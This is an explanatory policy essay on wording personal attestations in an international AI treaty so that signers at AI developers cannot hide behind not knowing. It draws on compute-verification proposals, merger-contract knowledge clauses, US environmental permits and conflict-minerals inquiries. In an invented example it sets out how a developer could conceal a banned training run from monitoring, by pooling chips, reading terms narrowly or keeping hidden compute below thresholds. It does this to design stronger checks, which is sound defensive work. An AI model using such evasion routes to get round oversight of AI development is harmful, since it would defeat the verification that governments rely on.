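# Drafting personal attestations for an AI treaty so that signers cannot rely on not knowing

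## What a personal attestation would do in an AI agreement

A personal attestation is a signed statement by a named person that certain facts are true or certain duties were done, with a penalty if the statement is false. Executives sign attestations about their companies' accounts, and factory managers sign them about emissions. Under an international agreement on AI, a signer at each developer could attest at fixed intervals that the developer had kept the rules. A developer is a company or state body that trains AI models covered by the agreement. The attestation would go to a verifying body, the international organisation or foreign government that checks compliance.

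Nobody at a large developer sees everything that happens there, so a signer will usually want to add "to the best of my knowledge" or something like it. This phrase, called a knowledge qualifier, limits the statement to what the signer knows or believes. It protects an honest signer who turns out to be wrong, but it also protects one who deliberately avoided finding out. Most of the drafting problem is distinguishing between the two.

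### How states could check an AI agreement

Many proposed rules concern training runs, the long computations in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. Researchers measure a run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, which regulators use as a rough proxy for how dangerous the model might be. The largest runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, so inspectors can look for the chips.

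Verification starts with a state or developer declaring which chips it has and what it used them for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the remaining work into two tasks. The verifying body must confirm that the chips were used as declared and within the rules, and that nothing went undeclared, either on known chips or in an unreported data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this could work. A data centre's operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, and the verifier tests the entries, for instance by re-running part of a job on machines that both sides trust. The operator then argues that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a prohibited run.

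Hardware could supply much of the evidence. Chips can log traces of their own activity, taps can intercept data passing between chips, and sensors can record power draw. In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that a determined state could probably get round these tools until further research made them more secure. Precise monitoring might also need one device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. Inspections are cruder, but Scher and Thiergart point out that they could start at once if governments let inspectors into data centres to count chips and set up cameras.

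The workforce is the other source of evidence. Baker and colleagues group three mechanisms under personnel-based verification: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and the work of national intelligence agencies. They do not list personal attestations, but these also rely on the fact that large groups find it hard to keep a secret. To show how large the groups are, Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers had named for well-known models. OpenAI listed 287 people for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. The companies defined "contributor" differently, and the GPT-4 figure leaves out Microsoft, which helped with the infrastructure. The lists probably also omit data-centre builders, suppliers and product staff, some of whom might notice a violation.

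Secrecy depends on how many people would have to know about a violation and keep quiet, and a contributor list does not give that number. A developer intent on cheating could confine the secret to a small, vetted and closely watched group. Automation may shrink the workforce further, although someone still has to lead the organisation and maintain the data centres. Baker and colleagues conclude that personnel-based checks are simple, have good precedents and can be used at short notice, but that their reliability is unclear. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful and call whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective". Both papers draw on earlier literature and conversations with experts, so their difference is a matter of judgement.

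The attestations discussed here come from people, who can be fined or punished more severely. Writers on AI verification also use "attestation" for something a chip does, such as sending a cryptographically secured message about its location.

### What a signature adds

A personal attestation would supplement an organisation's declaration. If a declaration proves false, the organisation can blame a mix-up between departments. A signature gives one identifiable person a reason to sort out the mix-up beforehand. It also puts an account of events on record early. An interviewer has to catch a lie as somebody tells it, whereas a verifying body with a year of signed statements can compare them with later evidence, such as a power bill or chip count that does not match.

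Attestations also reveal few secrets. A statement about whether a run took place discloses nothing about the model's design, whereas exposing the design is a serious worry with closer forms of inspection. A refusal to sign is also informative. In nuclear non-proliferation, Baker and colleagues observe, verifiers can presume a violation when a party will not cooperate, or the agreement can define the refusal itself as a breach. An AI treaty could treat a missing signature the same way. It could also build on existing industry practices. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip design normally takes several layers of sign-off and leaves a paper trail.

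A personal attestation works by changing what people do before they sign and by giving the verifying body something to punish afterwards. It does not detect violations, so those have to be discovered through chips, inspectors or informants.

The argument about secrecy also shows how a knowledge qualifier weakens an attestation. Suppose a developer wants to hide a banned run. If the signer must state without qualification that no such run took place, the developer needs someone who will knowingly lie or risk signing a statement that might be false. If the signer states it only "to the best of my knowledge", the developer can choose someone far from the work and keep them away from it, so the attestation doesn't increase the number of people who have to keep the secret.

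### AI agreements and US law in late 2026

By early December 2026 no AI treaty required attestations of this kind. The United States and China had agreed on little more than a communication channel for AI incidents and a November dialogue on risks, both promised at a summit in Washington in September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit closed "without a formal AI agreement". In the official summaries, the White House wrote of "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese State Council wrote of "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In mid-November it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*,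 2026).

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for four layers of checks, including outside assessors and independent board-level oversight, but largely leaves the companies to police themselves. A pledge about future conduct differs from an attestation because it asserts no fact that could later prove false. In US states, the most demanding bills failed while measures close to existing industry practice became law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison through June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

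The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a stricter proposal, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill has been pending in committee since July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would require a developer with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties of their own on these subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315 as examples of the laws this clause targets.

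The House bill's audit and verification provisions require personal certifications from the auditor and the verifier, but not from anyone at the developer. The lead auditor must sign to certify the audit's results. The very largest developers would also hire a licensed verification organisation, whose lead partner must certify, at least every six months, that its report is accurate and omits nothing material. The bill ties some of the developer's own duties to knowledge. A developer may not "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement in the public report that accompanies a new model, and statements that were reasonable and in good faith are exempt. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident runs from when the developer "learns facts" that point to one. The wording of other provisions does not require proof that anyone at the developer knew, including the one that fines a developer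 for a material misrepresentation or omission in its formal response to an assessment.

### An invented developer and its quarterly statement

The following example is invented. An agreement bans unlicensed training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the FRONTIER Act. One developer has 100,000 chips and 60 team leads, each of whom decides what one team's share of the chips will do. Every quarter the head of compute, the manager in charge of all the chips, signs this sentence for the verifying body:

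> To the best of my knowledge, no unlicensed training run above 10²⁶ operations took place at this developer during the quarter.

A banned run fits easily into that quarter. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the whole fleet performs 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and reaches the limit in about 29 days. A run on 40,000 of the chips reaches it in about 72 days, while most of the fleet does other work. An average team has about 1,700 chips, which in a full quarter perform only about 5% of the limit, so it could not break the rule alone. Twenty average teams pooling their chips would have barely enough computing power to break it within the quarter.

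Even if a banned run has taken place, the head of compute can still sign a literally true sentence in at least five ways.

1. The signer did not ask. The software that assigns jobs to chips kept a log of the run, and the head of compute could have opened it in minutes. Nobody mentioned the run and the log stayed closed, so the signer knew nothing that contradicted the sentence.

2. Nobody told the signer. Here the head of compute did ask all 60 team leads. The few who knew kept quiet, or a security rule confined the project to people with a need to know. Those who hid the run signed nothing.

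3. The signer read a term narrowly. The developer spent 8 × 10²⁵ operations on a model's initial training and another 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model improves through scored attempts at tasks. The total is over the limit, but a signer who takes "training run" to mean the first stage sees no breach. The House bill closes this particular gap by counting later stages towards the total. Others are easy to find, such as whether a run that stops and resumes is one run or two.

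4. The signer relied on old information. The 40,000-chip run began on 2 July and crossed the limit on 12 September. The latest usage report on the head of compute's desk covers the period to 31 August and puts the run at about 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations, safely legal. A careful reader would have seen the breach coming, but the sentence requires no such care.

5. The signer relied on a subordinate who did the same. A person lower in the organisation who signs a statement on which the signer relies is a sub-certifier. Suppose all 60 team leads act as sub-certifiers, each writing "to the best of my knowledge". Twenty of them lent their chips to a pooled run, and each saw about a twentieth of the permitted total. All 61 statements are true, and nobody added up the shares.

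A head of compute who asked 60 colleagues and heard nothing has done a fair part of the job, while one who left the log closed may have done so on purpose, but their signed statements look the same. When the verifying body eventually finds the run, it cannot show that the statement was false without proving what the signer knew months earlier. No single fix would cover every case. A duty to ask would get the log opened, but it would not settle what counts as a run or get the truth from a team lead who has decided to keep quiet.

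## Why a knowledge standard rewards ignorance, and which standards could replace it

A signer who writes "to the best of my knowledge" is usually better off not investigating. The phrase sets an actual-knowledge standard, which covers only what the signer is aware of and imposes no duty to find out more, so a signer can break it only by lying about what they know. A hypothetical example with small numbers shows how strong the incentive not to investigate is and what would remove it.

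### The price of asking

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the developer's records contain a banned training run that nobody has reported. Asking around and reading the logs costs the signer 1 unit of time and trouble, and always uncovers the run if there was one. Finding and reporting a run costs the signer 40, mostly in damage to a career at the company that did it. Under an actual-knowledge standard, the average costs are:

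- Not asking: 0
- Asking: 1 + 0.05 × 40 = 3

A signer could also ask, find the run and lie about it. This is worse for the signer than not asking, because the inquiry still costs 1 and lying risks punishment. Raising the penalty for lying therefore has no effect on a signer who plans never to ask.

Now let the agreement require an inquiry, and let the verifying body audit 10% of signers to see whether they made one. If the penalty for skipping the inquiry is F, not asking costs 0.1 × F on average, so F must exceed 30 before asking becomes the cheaper choice. In general:

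F > (c + pL) / a

Here c is the cost of the inquiry, p the chance of a breach, L the signer's loss from finding and reporting it, and a the chance of an audit. Auditing 30% of signers would lower the threshold from 30 to 10. Treating signers more gently when they report a breach, so that L falls from 40 to 10, would lower it from 30 to 15.

The more a signer suspects a breach, the higher the penalty needed to make asking worthwhile. A signer who puts the chance of a breach at 50% expects asking to cost 21, and only a penalty above 210 would persuade that signer to ask. So a penalty set for the average signer is least likely to persuade the people with the best reason to ask.

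The size of the penalty needed also depends on what triggers it. Suppose the agreement requires no inquiry but punishes any false statement, whatever the signer knew, and the verifying body discovers 10% of hidden runs. A signer who doesn't ask now faces an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.1 × the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 600, twenty times the earlier figure. It must be this much larger because the verifying body can punish a skipped inquiry in any quarter, but a false denial only in the one quarter out of twenty when there is a breach to deny.

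The model leaves out several reasons to ask questions. Many signers would ask out of conscience, or to avoid becoming known as the executive who noticed nothing, and an early discovery may do everyone less harm than a late one. The model also leaves out a reason not to ask, which is that an employer may resent the questions even when the answers are innocent. Nobody knows the true chance of a breach, and the loss of a career or a prison term is hard to express in the model's units. The numbers show which way the incentives point and which changes matter most, but they are no guide to setting a real fine.

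### Sellers who choose not to know

Economists have studied the same incentive in sellers. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) considers a firm that can test its product before selling it. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent firm has something to hide, so the firm tests and publishes the result. If the law requires the firm to disclose any result it has, buyers infer from silence only that the firm did not test. The paper therefore finds that a seller will avoid testing and disclosing only if disclosure is mandatory. An actual-knowledge attestation resembles the mandatory rule. The signer must report any known breach, so a signer who never looked for breaches can still truthfully sign a clean statement.

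However, duties to disclose do not always discourage inquiry. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) considered cases where information makes the thing sold more valuable, and concluded that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable, but that buyers might need the freedom to keep silent. An oil company, for instance, has little reason to survey a farm if it must tell the farmer what it found before making an offer.

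Shavell's conclusion about sellers assumes that both sides start with the same information. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) drop that assumption in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*. They imagine a homeowner who, after ten years in the house, suspects that underground water threatens the foundations. A surveyor could settle the question, and somebody could then repair any damage. If owners must show buyers the surveyor's report, those with strong suspicions do not hire a surveyor, because without a report they can pass for owners of sounder houses. The head of compute is in much the same position. After years at the developer, he or she has hunches about which teams cut corners, and the verifying body does not.

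These models concern prices, and a treaty has no buyer who can offer less when silence seems suspicious. The nearest substitute is an inspector who looks harder at signers who did not investigate, but the inspector would need to know who they are. Heavier penalties for withholding known facts may not help, even in a market. In the model in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017), sellers disclosed less often as damages or the chance of getting caught went up. Those damages go to the buyers, so the result may not hold for fines paid to a treaty body.

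### Experiments on chosen ignorance

People also avoid information when knowing it carries no penalty. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked participants to choose between two payments, each of which also affected a stranger. Option A paid the participant $6 and option B paid $5. In one version, the stranger got $1 under A and $5 under B, so being fair cost the participant $1. In the other, the stranger's payments were swapped, so A was better for both. Participants did not know which version they were playing but could click a button to find out for free. About 44% chose without clicking. Participants also behaved significantly less generously than a comparison group who could see all the payments from the start.

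The finding has held up reasonably well. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment on the original paper, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis, covered 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in games of this type. About 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when the information was optional than when the experimenters provided it.

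*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that the rate of ignorance ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies. It also lists null results, including some from Norway and from donation experiments. Some of the ignorance may be due to inattention.

The 40% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many executives would behave this way. Most of the studies that Grossman and Hua reviewed used university subject pools, and the participants in the meta-analysis were typically between 22 and 38, according to Simply Psychology's *Choosing Not to Know May Undermine Altruism*. They played for a few dollars, usually anonymously. An executive signs by name, has lawyers and weeks to think, and could lose a job by asking too much or too little. These pressures are far stronger than those in the laboratory, and they can encourage or discourage asking. Still, the experiments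 make it harder to argue that decent people will seek out the information anyway, since participants avoided it even when it was free and its only drawback was that they would lose an excuse.

The effect of how the choice is presented probably carries over to a treaty better than the rate of ignorance does. In an earlier experiment by Grossman, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to see the payments, and fell further when the payments appeared unless they declined. A treaty could copy that default by having the chip logs sent to the signer automatically. This would not fully solve the problem, since Grossman and Hua also cite a study in which many people actively chose ignorance.

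A simpler change, moving the signature to the top of the form, appears to do nothing. In 2012 Lisa Shu and colleagues reported in the journal *PNAS* that people were more honest if they signed a declaration of truthfulness before filling in a form rather than after. Government agencies took up the idea. In 2020 the same researchers and two others reported in *PNAS* that they could not reproduce the result. Five related experiments with 4,559 participants and one direct repetition with 1,235 showed no effect. The following year the blog Data Colada published evidence that the 2012 paper's field study of car-insurance customers used fabricated data, and *PNAS* retracted the paper. The failed replications tested where people sign, not whether signing under threat of a penalty changes what they do.

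### A ladder of knowledge standards

If people will avoid knowledge that hurts them, the wording has to penalize avoidance. Merger contracts offer the most developed examples of such wording. When one company buys another, the seller makes dozens of statements about the business and usually has to compensate the buyer if one is false. Sellers want to limit these statements to what they know and buyers want no limit, so their lawyers negotiate the wording. The standards below run roughly from weakest to strictest, each with sample wording for the head of compute. "Banned run" means an unlicensed training run above 10²⁶ operations at the developer during the quarter.

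The weakest is actual knowledge:

> To my actual knowledge, no banned run took place.

A seller's version of the knowledge standard in Law Insider's clause collection counts only what two named people currently know, and disclaims any duty to investigate or even to read the documents gathered for the sale. The Illinois General Assembly's *Emissions Report Certification* (1997) is a little stronger. It requires the signer of a factory's emissions report to certify that they have reviewed it and that it is true "to the best of my knowledge and belief", based on data available to the people who prepared it. The signer must read the report but need not ask what the preparers left out.

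An actual-knowledge statement catches only signers who lie. It leaves open all five ways the head of compute could sign truthfully after a banned run.

Many courts narrow the gap by treating wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding a fact that one suspects to be true, as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the person must believe that the fact very probably exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A head of compute who told a deputy "don't send me the July log" would probably meet this test, but one who never opened the log probably would not. The verifying body would also need evidence of what the signer suspected. The US False Claims Act goes further and counts reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge. A treaty would do better to define wilful blindness in its own text than to depend on how each country's courts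 interpret it.

The next standard is belief after reasonable inquiry, the investigation a careful person in the signer's position would make:

> I have made reasonable inquiry, and on that basis I believe that no banned run took place.

A signer who attests "after reasonable inquiry" has to open the log and cannot rely on a usage report that stops a month before the quarter ends. The attestation still needs to list the steps that inquiry requires, or the signer and the verifying body will disagree about what was reasonable.

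Merger lawyers have largely settled on some version of this, which they call constructive knowledge: what a person ought to have known, usually after due inquiry. The American Bar Association's latest study covered 139 agreements from 2024 and early 2025, and 90% used such a definition, according to Goulston & Storrs' *2025 ABA Private Target M&A Deal Points Study* (2026). The share was 52% in the 2005 study and 92% in the 2023 study, according to the same law firm's *2023 Trends in Private Target M&A* (2024). SRS Acquiom (2025), which provides services to the parties in such deals, found between 93% and 96% in each of the three most recent years of its own data.

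Fewer contracts explain what the inquiry involves. Among the constructive-knowledge definitions in the American Bar Association's *Private Target M&A Deal Points Study* (2023), 73% referred to reasonable or due inquiry without defining it. Those definitions appeared in about two thirds of all the deals. Another 6% relied on what officers would learn by doing their jobs diligently, and most of the remaining 21% identified people whom the seller had to ask. The samples cover only part of the market. Pearlman and Paterno explain in *Announcing the ABA's 2025 Private Target Mergers & Acquisitions Deal Points Study* that every buyer was a public company that had to publish the agreement, and that prices ranged from $25 million to $900 million. Still, few sellers in these deals got an actual-knowledge standard, though they had good reason to insist on one.

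A treaty should not copy the merger wording unchanged. The usual definition adds to the seller's knowledge whatever certain people *would have* learned from an inquiry. If there was no breach to find, a seller who never inquired has made no false statement. This is acceptable to a buyer, because a breach that never happened costs the buyer nothing. A verifying body, however, wants an inquiry to take place every quarter. Anyone who signs the sample sentence above asserts that an inquiry took place, so the statement is false whenever the signer skipped it. In the invented case, a penalty just above 30 is then enough, whereas the merger wording alone would require one above 600.

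Another way to strengthen the statement is to widen the circle of people whose knowledge counts:

> Neither I nor anyone in the listed group knows of a banned run.

Merger contracts almost always do this. In the latest American Bar Association figures, tabulated by the law firm Whiteford, 99% of knowledge definitions identify particular people. Goulston & Storrs advises buyers to include whoever controls the matter and whoever is most likely to know about it. At the invented developer, these would be the 60 team leads and the administrators of the software that assigns jobs to chips. If a team lead knew about the run and told no one, the head of compute's statement would still be false.

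If the attestation names the people whose knowledge counts, a dishonest developer also learns whom to keep uninformed. It is safer to define the group by role, as everyone able to assign chips. The wording must also count what the group's members know *between them*. Otherwise, it would not cover a training run that pooled chips from twenty teams if each member knew only about one team's share.

Imputed knowledge could expose an honest signer to punishment for a secret that colleagues kept. The agreement can prevent this by penalizing only the developer if the signer asked properly and a colleague hid the run. If the signer knew or did not ask, the agreement can penalize both the signer and the developer.

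A stricter test asks what the signer should have known:

> I do not know of a banned run, and there is none that I should have known of.

Winston & Strawn's *Defining Knowledge in a Purchase Agreement* explains that a court applying an objective test looks at what a reasonable person should have known. The signer's honest belief is therefore no defence. A head of compute who relied on the August usage report would fail this test, because a careful manager would have worked out that the run was about to cross the limit. The drawback is that whoever judges the signer already knows that a run took place, so the warning signs look much plainer than they did during a busy quarter.

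The strictest option has no qualifier at all, which merger lawyers call a flat statement:

> No banned run took place.

The sentence is false if the run happened, so the closed log, the silent team leads, the old report and the subordinates' careful wording no longer excuse the signer. The signer could still rely on a narrow reading of "training run". No knowledge standard can fix that, so the agreement has to define the term.

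Flat statements are common in mergers, even on subjects where no seller could be certain. Every contract in the American Bar Association's 2023 sample included a statement that the business complied with the law, and none of them limited it to the seller's knowledge. Sellers can accept this because a false statement usually costs them only part of the price. In the 2025 study, the cap on ordinary claims averaged about 17% of the deal's value, and 63% of the contracts referred to insurance against false statements. A flat statement in a merger decides who bears a loss, even if the seller did nothing wrong. A head of compute who faces a personal fine or a ban from the industry has much more to fear from an honest mistake, and might refuse to sign.

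Goulston & Storrs sensibly suggest that a seller deserves a knowledge qualifier when a fact is outside the seller's control or reasonable diligence could not establish it. Contracts often make this distinction within one sentence, where the seller states flatly that no lawsuit is pending but states only "to the Seller's knowledge" that nobody has threatened one. An AI agreement could do the same. A developer controls its own chips and has records of what they did, so the developer, as an organisation, could make a flat statement about them. It could fairly qualify a statement about what a business partner did with chips in another country.

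### The knowledge clause for the invented developer

For the head of compute personally, the best combination is a stated inquiry with a broad definition of knowledge. It gives the verifying body something to punish in a quarter without a breach, and it spares a signer who looked properly and missed a well-kept secret. The quarterly statement would now read:

> I have made reasonable inquiry into the use of this developer's chips during the quarter. To my knowledge, no unlicensed training run above 10²⁶ operations took place at this developer during the quarter.

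The agreement would define the signer's knowledge:

> The signer's knowledge includes what the signer actually knows, what reasonable inquiry would have shown, and what the people who can assign the developer's chips collectively know. A signer who suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing it. If the statement is false only because of facts that others knew and that reasonable inquiry would not have shown, the developer, not the signer, bears the penalty.

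## Inquiry steps the signer must take

Under an actual-knowledge standard, not knowing is a complete defence. But if signers attest that they made a reasonable inquiry, a signer who says they never opened the log admits that the attestation was false.

However, the clause drafted so far does not define "reasonable". The head of compute might think that one email to the 60 team leads was enough, while the verifying body expected a job-by-job account of the chips. A court would have to choose between these interpretations years later. American air-pollution law has used the same undefined phrase for more than thirty years.

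### "Reasonable inquiry" in air permits

The US Clean Air Act requires large sources of air pollution to hold an operating permit. A "responsible official", a senior officer of the company or in some cases the plant manager, must certify the permit application and then the plant's compliance at least once a year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a standard form, the *Certification of Truth, Accuracy, and Completeness*, for permits it issues itself. The official signing it certifies under penalty of law, "based on information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry", that the documents are true, accurate and complete. The form's instructions tell the official to review the information before signing.

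Neither the Act nor EPA's regulations defined a reasonable inquiry, so a Washington law firm tried to define the term for shipyards in the National Shipbuilding Research Program's *Title V Permit Certification Requirement* (1995). The firm's lawyers reported that EPA had no guidance to offer. One EPA official recommended common sense and said that honest applicants with a reasonable justification would not face legal action, but he did not speak for the enforcement division. The best clue was EPA's remark that it had modelled the phrase on Rule 11 of the federal court rules, which requires lawyers to look into the facts before they file a claim. Courts applying Rule 11 ask what was reasonable at the time of filing and try to avoid hindsight. The lawyers inferred that an official who certified something untrue would not automatically be at fault, and that a court would compare the official's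 inquiry with what peers would have considered reasonable.

Peers' conduct is a poor standard for judging a signer's inquiry under an AI agreement. Few people run computing at a large AI developer, and they have no settled practice for this kind of inquiry. If they all did very little, the standard would require very little. Courts in different countries might also disagree about how much inquiry is enough.

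The shipyard lawyers suggested three steps. The official should follow the application's preparation through meetings or detailed briefings, then read it and all the supporting documents page by page, and then question the team that wrote it. The lawyers supplied dozens of questions, such as who had identified the sources of emissions, what qualified those people to do it, and what difficulties arose. An unsupported assurance from plant staff that the application was complete would not be enough. The company should document every step.

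The lawyers were writing to protect their client. They called the chance of a lawsuit "minuscule" for anyone who documented the three steps, and advised marking some of the records as privileged so that the company might be able to withhold them from the government. An AI agreement can use the same steps, but the verifying body needs to be able to read the records.

EPA returned to the subject after its inspector general asked for guidance in 2005. EPA's non-binding *Implementation Guidance on Annual Compliance Certification Reporting and Statement of Basis Requirements* (2014) quotes "reasonable inquiry" in its passage on wording, again without defining it. The annual certification must identify each permit condition it covers and the method used to check it. EPA reasons that this detail ensures the official has reviewed each condition. That seems optimistic, because an assistant can copy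 last year's list. The guidance also notes that data from outside the permit's monitoring may reveal a violation, which suggests that an official should look beyond the required readings.

Pennsylvania's environment department reminded permit holders by email in March 2021 that signers must make a reasonable inquiry and also verify that reasonable procedures exist to keep the reports accurate. The email is reproduced in Pennsylvania DEP's *Compliance Certification Statements* (2022). Failing to do either is a violation, and the state can penalize both the company and the official. The second duty would matter at the invented developer too, because if the scheduling software fails to log some jobs, 60 honest team leads could all give the head of compute wrong figures.

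### The water-permit wording

US water permits use different wording. *Signatories to permit applications and reports*, as it currently appears in the federal government's online code (eCFR), has the signer certify that staff prepared the document under a system designed to have qualified people gather the information. The signer also certifies that, based on "my inquiry of the person or persons who manage the system" or of those who gathered the information, the result is true "to the best of my knowledge and belief".

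The air formula requires an adequate inquiry but does not specify whom the signer must ask. The water formula specifies the people but sets no standard for how thoroughly the signer must question them, so a signer could satisfy its literal terms by asking the right manager one question. EPA tried to prevent that reading in a 1980 policy statement, which the shipyard lawyers quote. Under that statement, the signer must understand the document well enough to question it and must ask at least the people who supervised the data collection. If their answers do not give a reasonable basis for belief, the signer must keep asking until there is one.

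EPA kept the knowledge qualifier because a senior officer may have no first-hand knowledge of the facts. It gave this reason when explaining a similar rule for hazardous-waste permits, and wrote that the officer could therefore rely on asking the people responsible. The head of compute is in the same position. A certification can also combine the knowledge qualifier with a duty to inquire. Companies that file plans for preventing chemical accidents certify to the best of the signer's knowledge, information and belief "formed after reasonable inquiry", according to eCFR's *Certification*.

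The closest model for a statement that "no banned run took place" comes from a water rule for metal finishers, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Monitoring requirements*. After asking those responsible for compliance, the signer certifies that to the best of their knowledge "no dumping of concentrated toxic organics into the wastewaters has occurred" since the last report. The permitting authority may accept this statement instead of monitoring the wastewater. An AI agreement should not let a signed statement replace monitoring, because without chip records or inspections nobody would be likely to discover a false one.

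Virginia uses the water wording for its air documents and adds two useful rules. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Certification of documents* does not require signers to supervise the work personally, but they must have enough authority to make sure it is done properly. It also requires anyone who later learns that a document was wrong to correct it promptly. Without the authority requirement, a developer could appoint a signer whose questions the team leads could ignore.

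### What happened when companies had to ask about minerals

The best evidence on mandatory inquiry comes from a US rule about minerals. In 2010 Congress set out to reduce the money that armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo made from tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. A 2012 rule from the securities regulator, the SEC, requires listed companies whose products need these metals to make a "reasonable country of origin inquiry" into whether the metals came from Congo or one of nine neighbouring countries.

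The SEC did not prescribe the steps, but a company must design its inquiry reasonably and carry it out in good faith. It cannot skip the inquiry because it uses only a little of a metal. It can usually rely on statements from suppliers or from the smelters that processed the metal, if it has reason to believe them. It does not need certainty or a response from every supplier, but it cannot ignore warning signs. If a smelter buys ore from many countries, including Congo, and the company cannot tell which ore went into its own metal, the company must begin a fuller investigation, called due diligence. The SEC explained that letting companies stop at that point would give them an incentive to avoid learning where their minerals came from.

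The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked the results in *Conflict Minerals* (2024), using a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports that companies filed in 2023. Estimates from the sample have margins of error of up to 10 percentage points.

| Result of the origin inquiry | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals may have come from the region | 29% | 47% |
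| Minerals did not come from the region | 19% | 15% |
| Company could not tell | 42% | 33% |

The rule got companies to ask, with about 97% making the inquiry in 2023, but many did not get answers. Of the companies that went on to due diligence, 62% could not determine whether their minerals came from the region. Comparison with earlier years shows no clear progress. GAO (2016) reported that 67% could not confirm the source in 2015, and the edition of GAO's *Conflict Minerals* on 2022 filings reported that 53% could not determine the origin.

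The main tool was a questionnaire. About 95% of companies surveyed their suppliers, nearly all with the same industry template. Some suppliers did not reply, and others described everything they sold instead of the parts the company had bought. About 43% of companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. Many companies were also several tiers removed from the smelter, so they were asking suppliers who did not know the answers either.

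The rule's critics see this as a lot of money for little information. Leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to President Trump in June asking him to end or waive the requirements. They cited an estimate, from a 2015 news article, that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance. If the estimate covers the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014, they spent an average of about $540,000 and 4,500 hours each. GAO found that the rule had not reduced violence in Congo, although the SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods.

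Enforcement has also been weak. Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* reports that SEC staff have said since 2017 that they would not recommend action against companies that skip the due-diligence step, though the origin inquiry is still required. Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End* explains that most companies have kept filing the fuller report anyway, partly because the staff statement was unclear.

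Even so, the inquiries do not seem designed to produce comforting answers. Between 2015 and 2023, the share of companies reporting that their minerals might come from the region rose by 18 percentage points, while the share ruling it out did not rise. The comparison with AI is imperfect because buying from the region is legal and a company that admits it risks mainly its reputation, whereas a signer who reports a banned run has more to lose.

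An answer of "unknown" can still be useful to a verifying body if the signer has to give it openly. It shows inspectors where to look, and it stops a signer from presenting a gap in the records as a clean result. Such answers should be rarer at an AI developer than in a mineral supply chain, because the head of compute is asking 60 colleagues about machines that the developer owns and can log. Chips rented from another company, or lent to one, are closer to the minerals case.

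### Questions for the invented developer

The head of compute should ask everyone who could assign chips at any time in the quarter, which means the 60 team leads, the administrators of the scheduling software, and anyone who held one of these jobs and has since left it. Each should get the same questions in writing:

1. What jobs ran on your chips this quarter, and how many operations did each use?
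2. Which chips did you lend or borrow, and who was on the other side?
3. Which jobs continued or added to a model from an earlier job?
4. What work on your chips can you not fully describe, and who can describe it?

None of the questions uses the phrase "training run", so nobody can justify leaving out reinforcement learning by reading that phrase narrowly. The second question would also reveal the pooled run from the original example, because twenty team leads would name the same borrower. The signer could then add up the shares and get about 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the limit.

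The signer should send the questions after the quarter ends and sign within 30 days of sending them. This leaves time to follow up on unanswered questions and prevents the signer from relying on an old usage report.

The signer should have to ask further questions when a reply is missing, two replies conflict, or somebody refuses to describe a piece of work. A shared pool of chips with no record of who used it is like the smelter with mixed ore, so the signer should have to trace the work done on it. The signer should also look more closely at all stages of any unlicensed run above 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is half the limit.

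The signer also needs to know when to stop, since nobody can prove that every chip was used only for permitted work at every moment. The SEC let companies stop with a small amount of metal unexplained, and an AI agreement can set a numerical threshold for unexplained computing work. The invented developer's chips could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations in a quarter. Suppose the signer may stop once every warning sign is resolved and the unexplained work is below 10²⁵ operations, about 3% of that total. A developer hiding slightly less than this each quarter would need more than ten quarters to complete a banned run from hidden work alone. It could finish sooner by adding the hidden work to a visible run kept just under half the limit to avoid the closer look, but this would still take more than five quarters.

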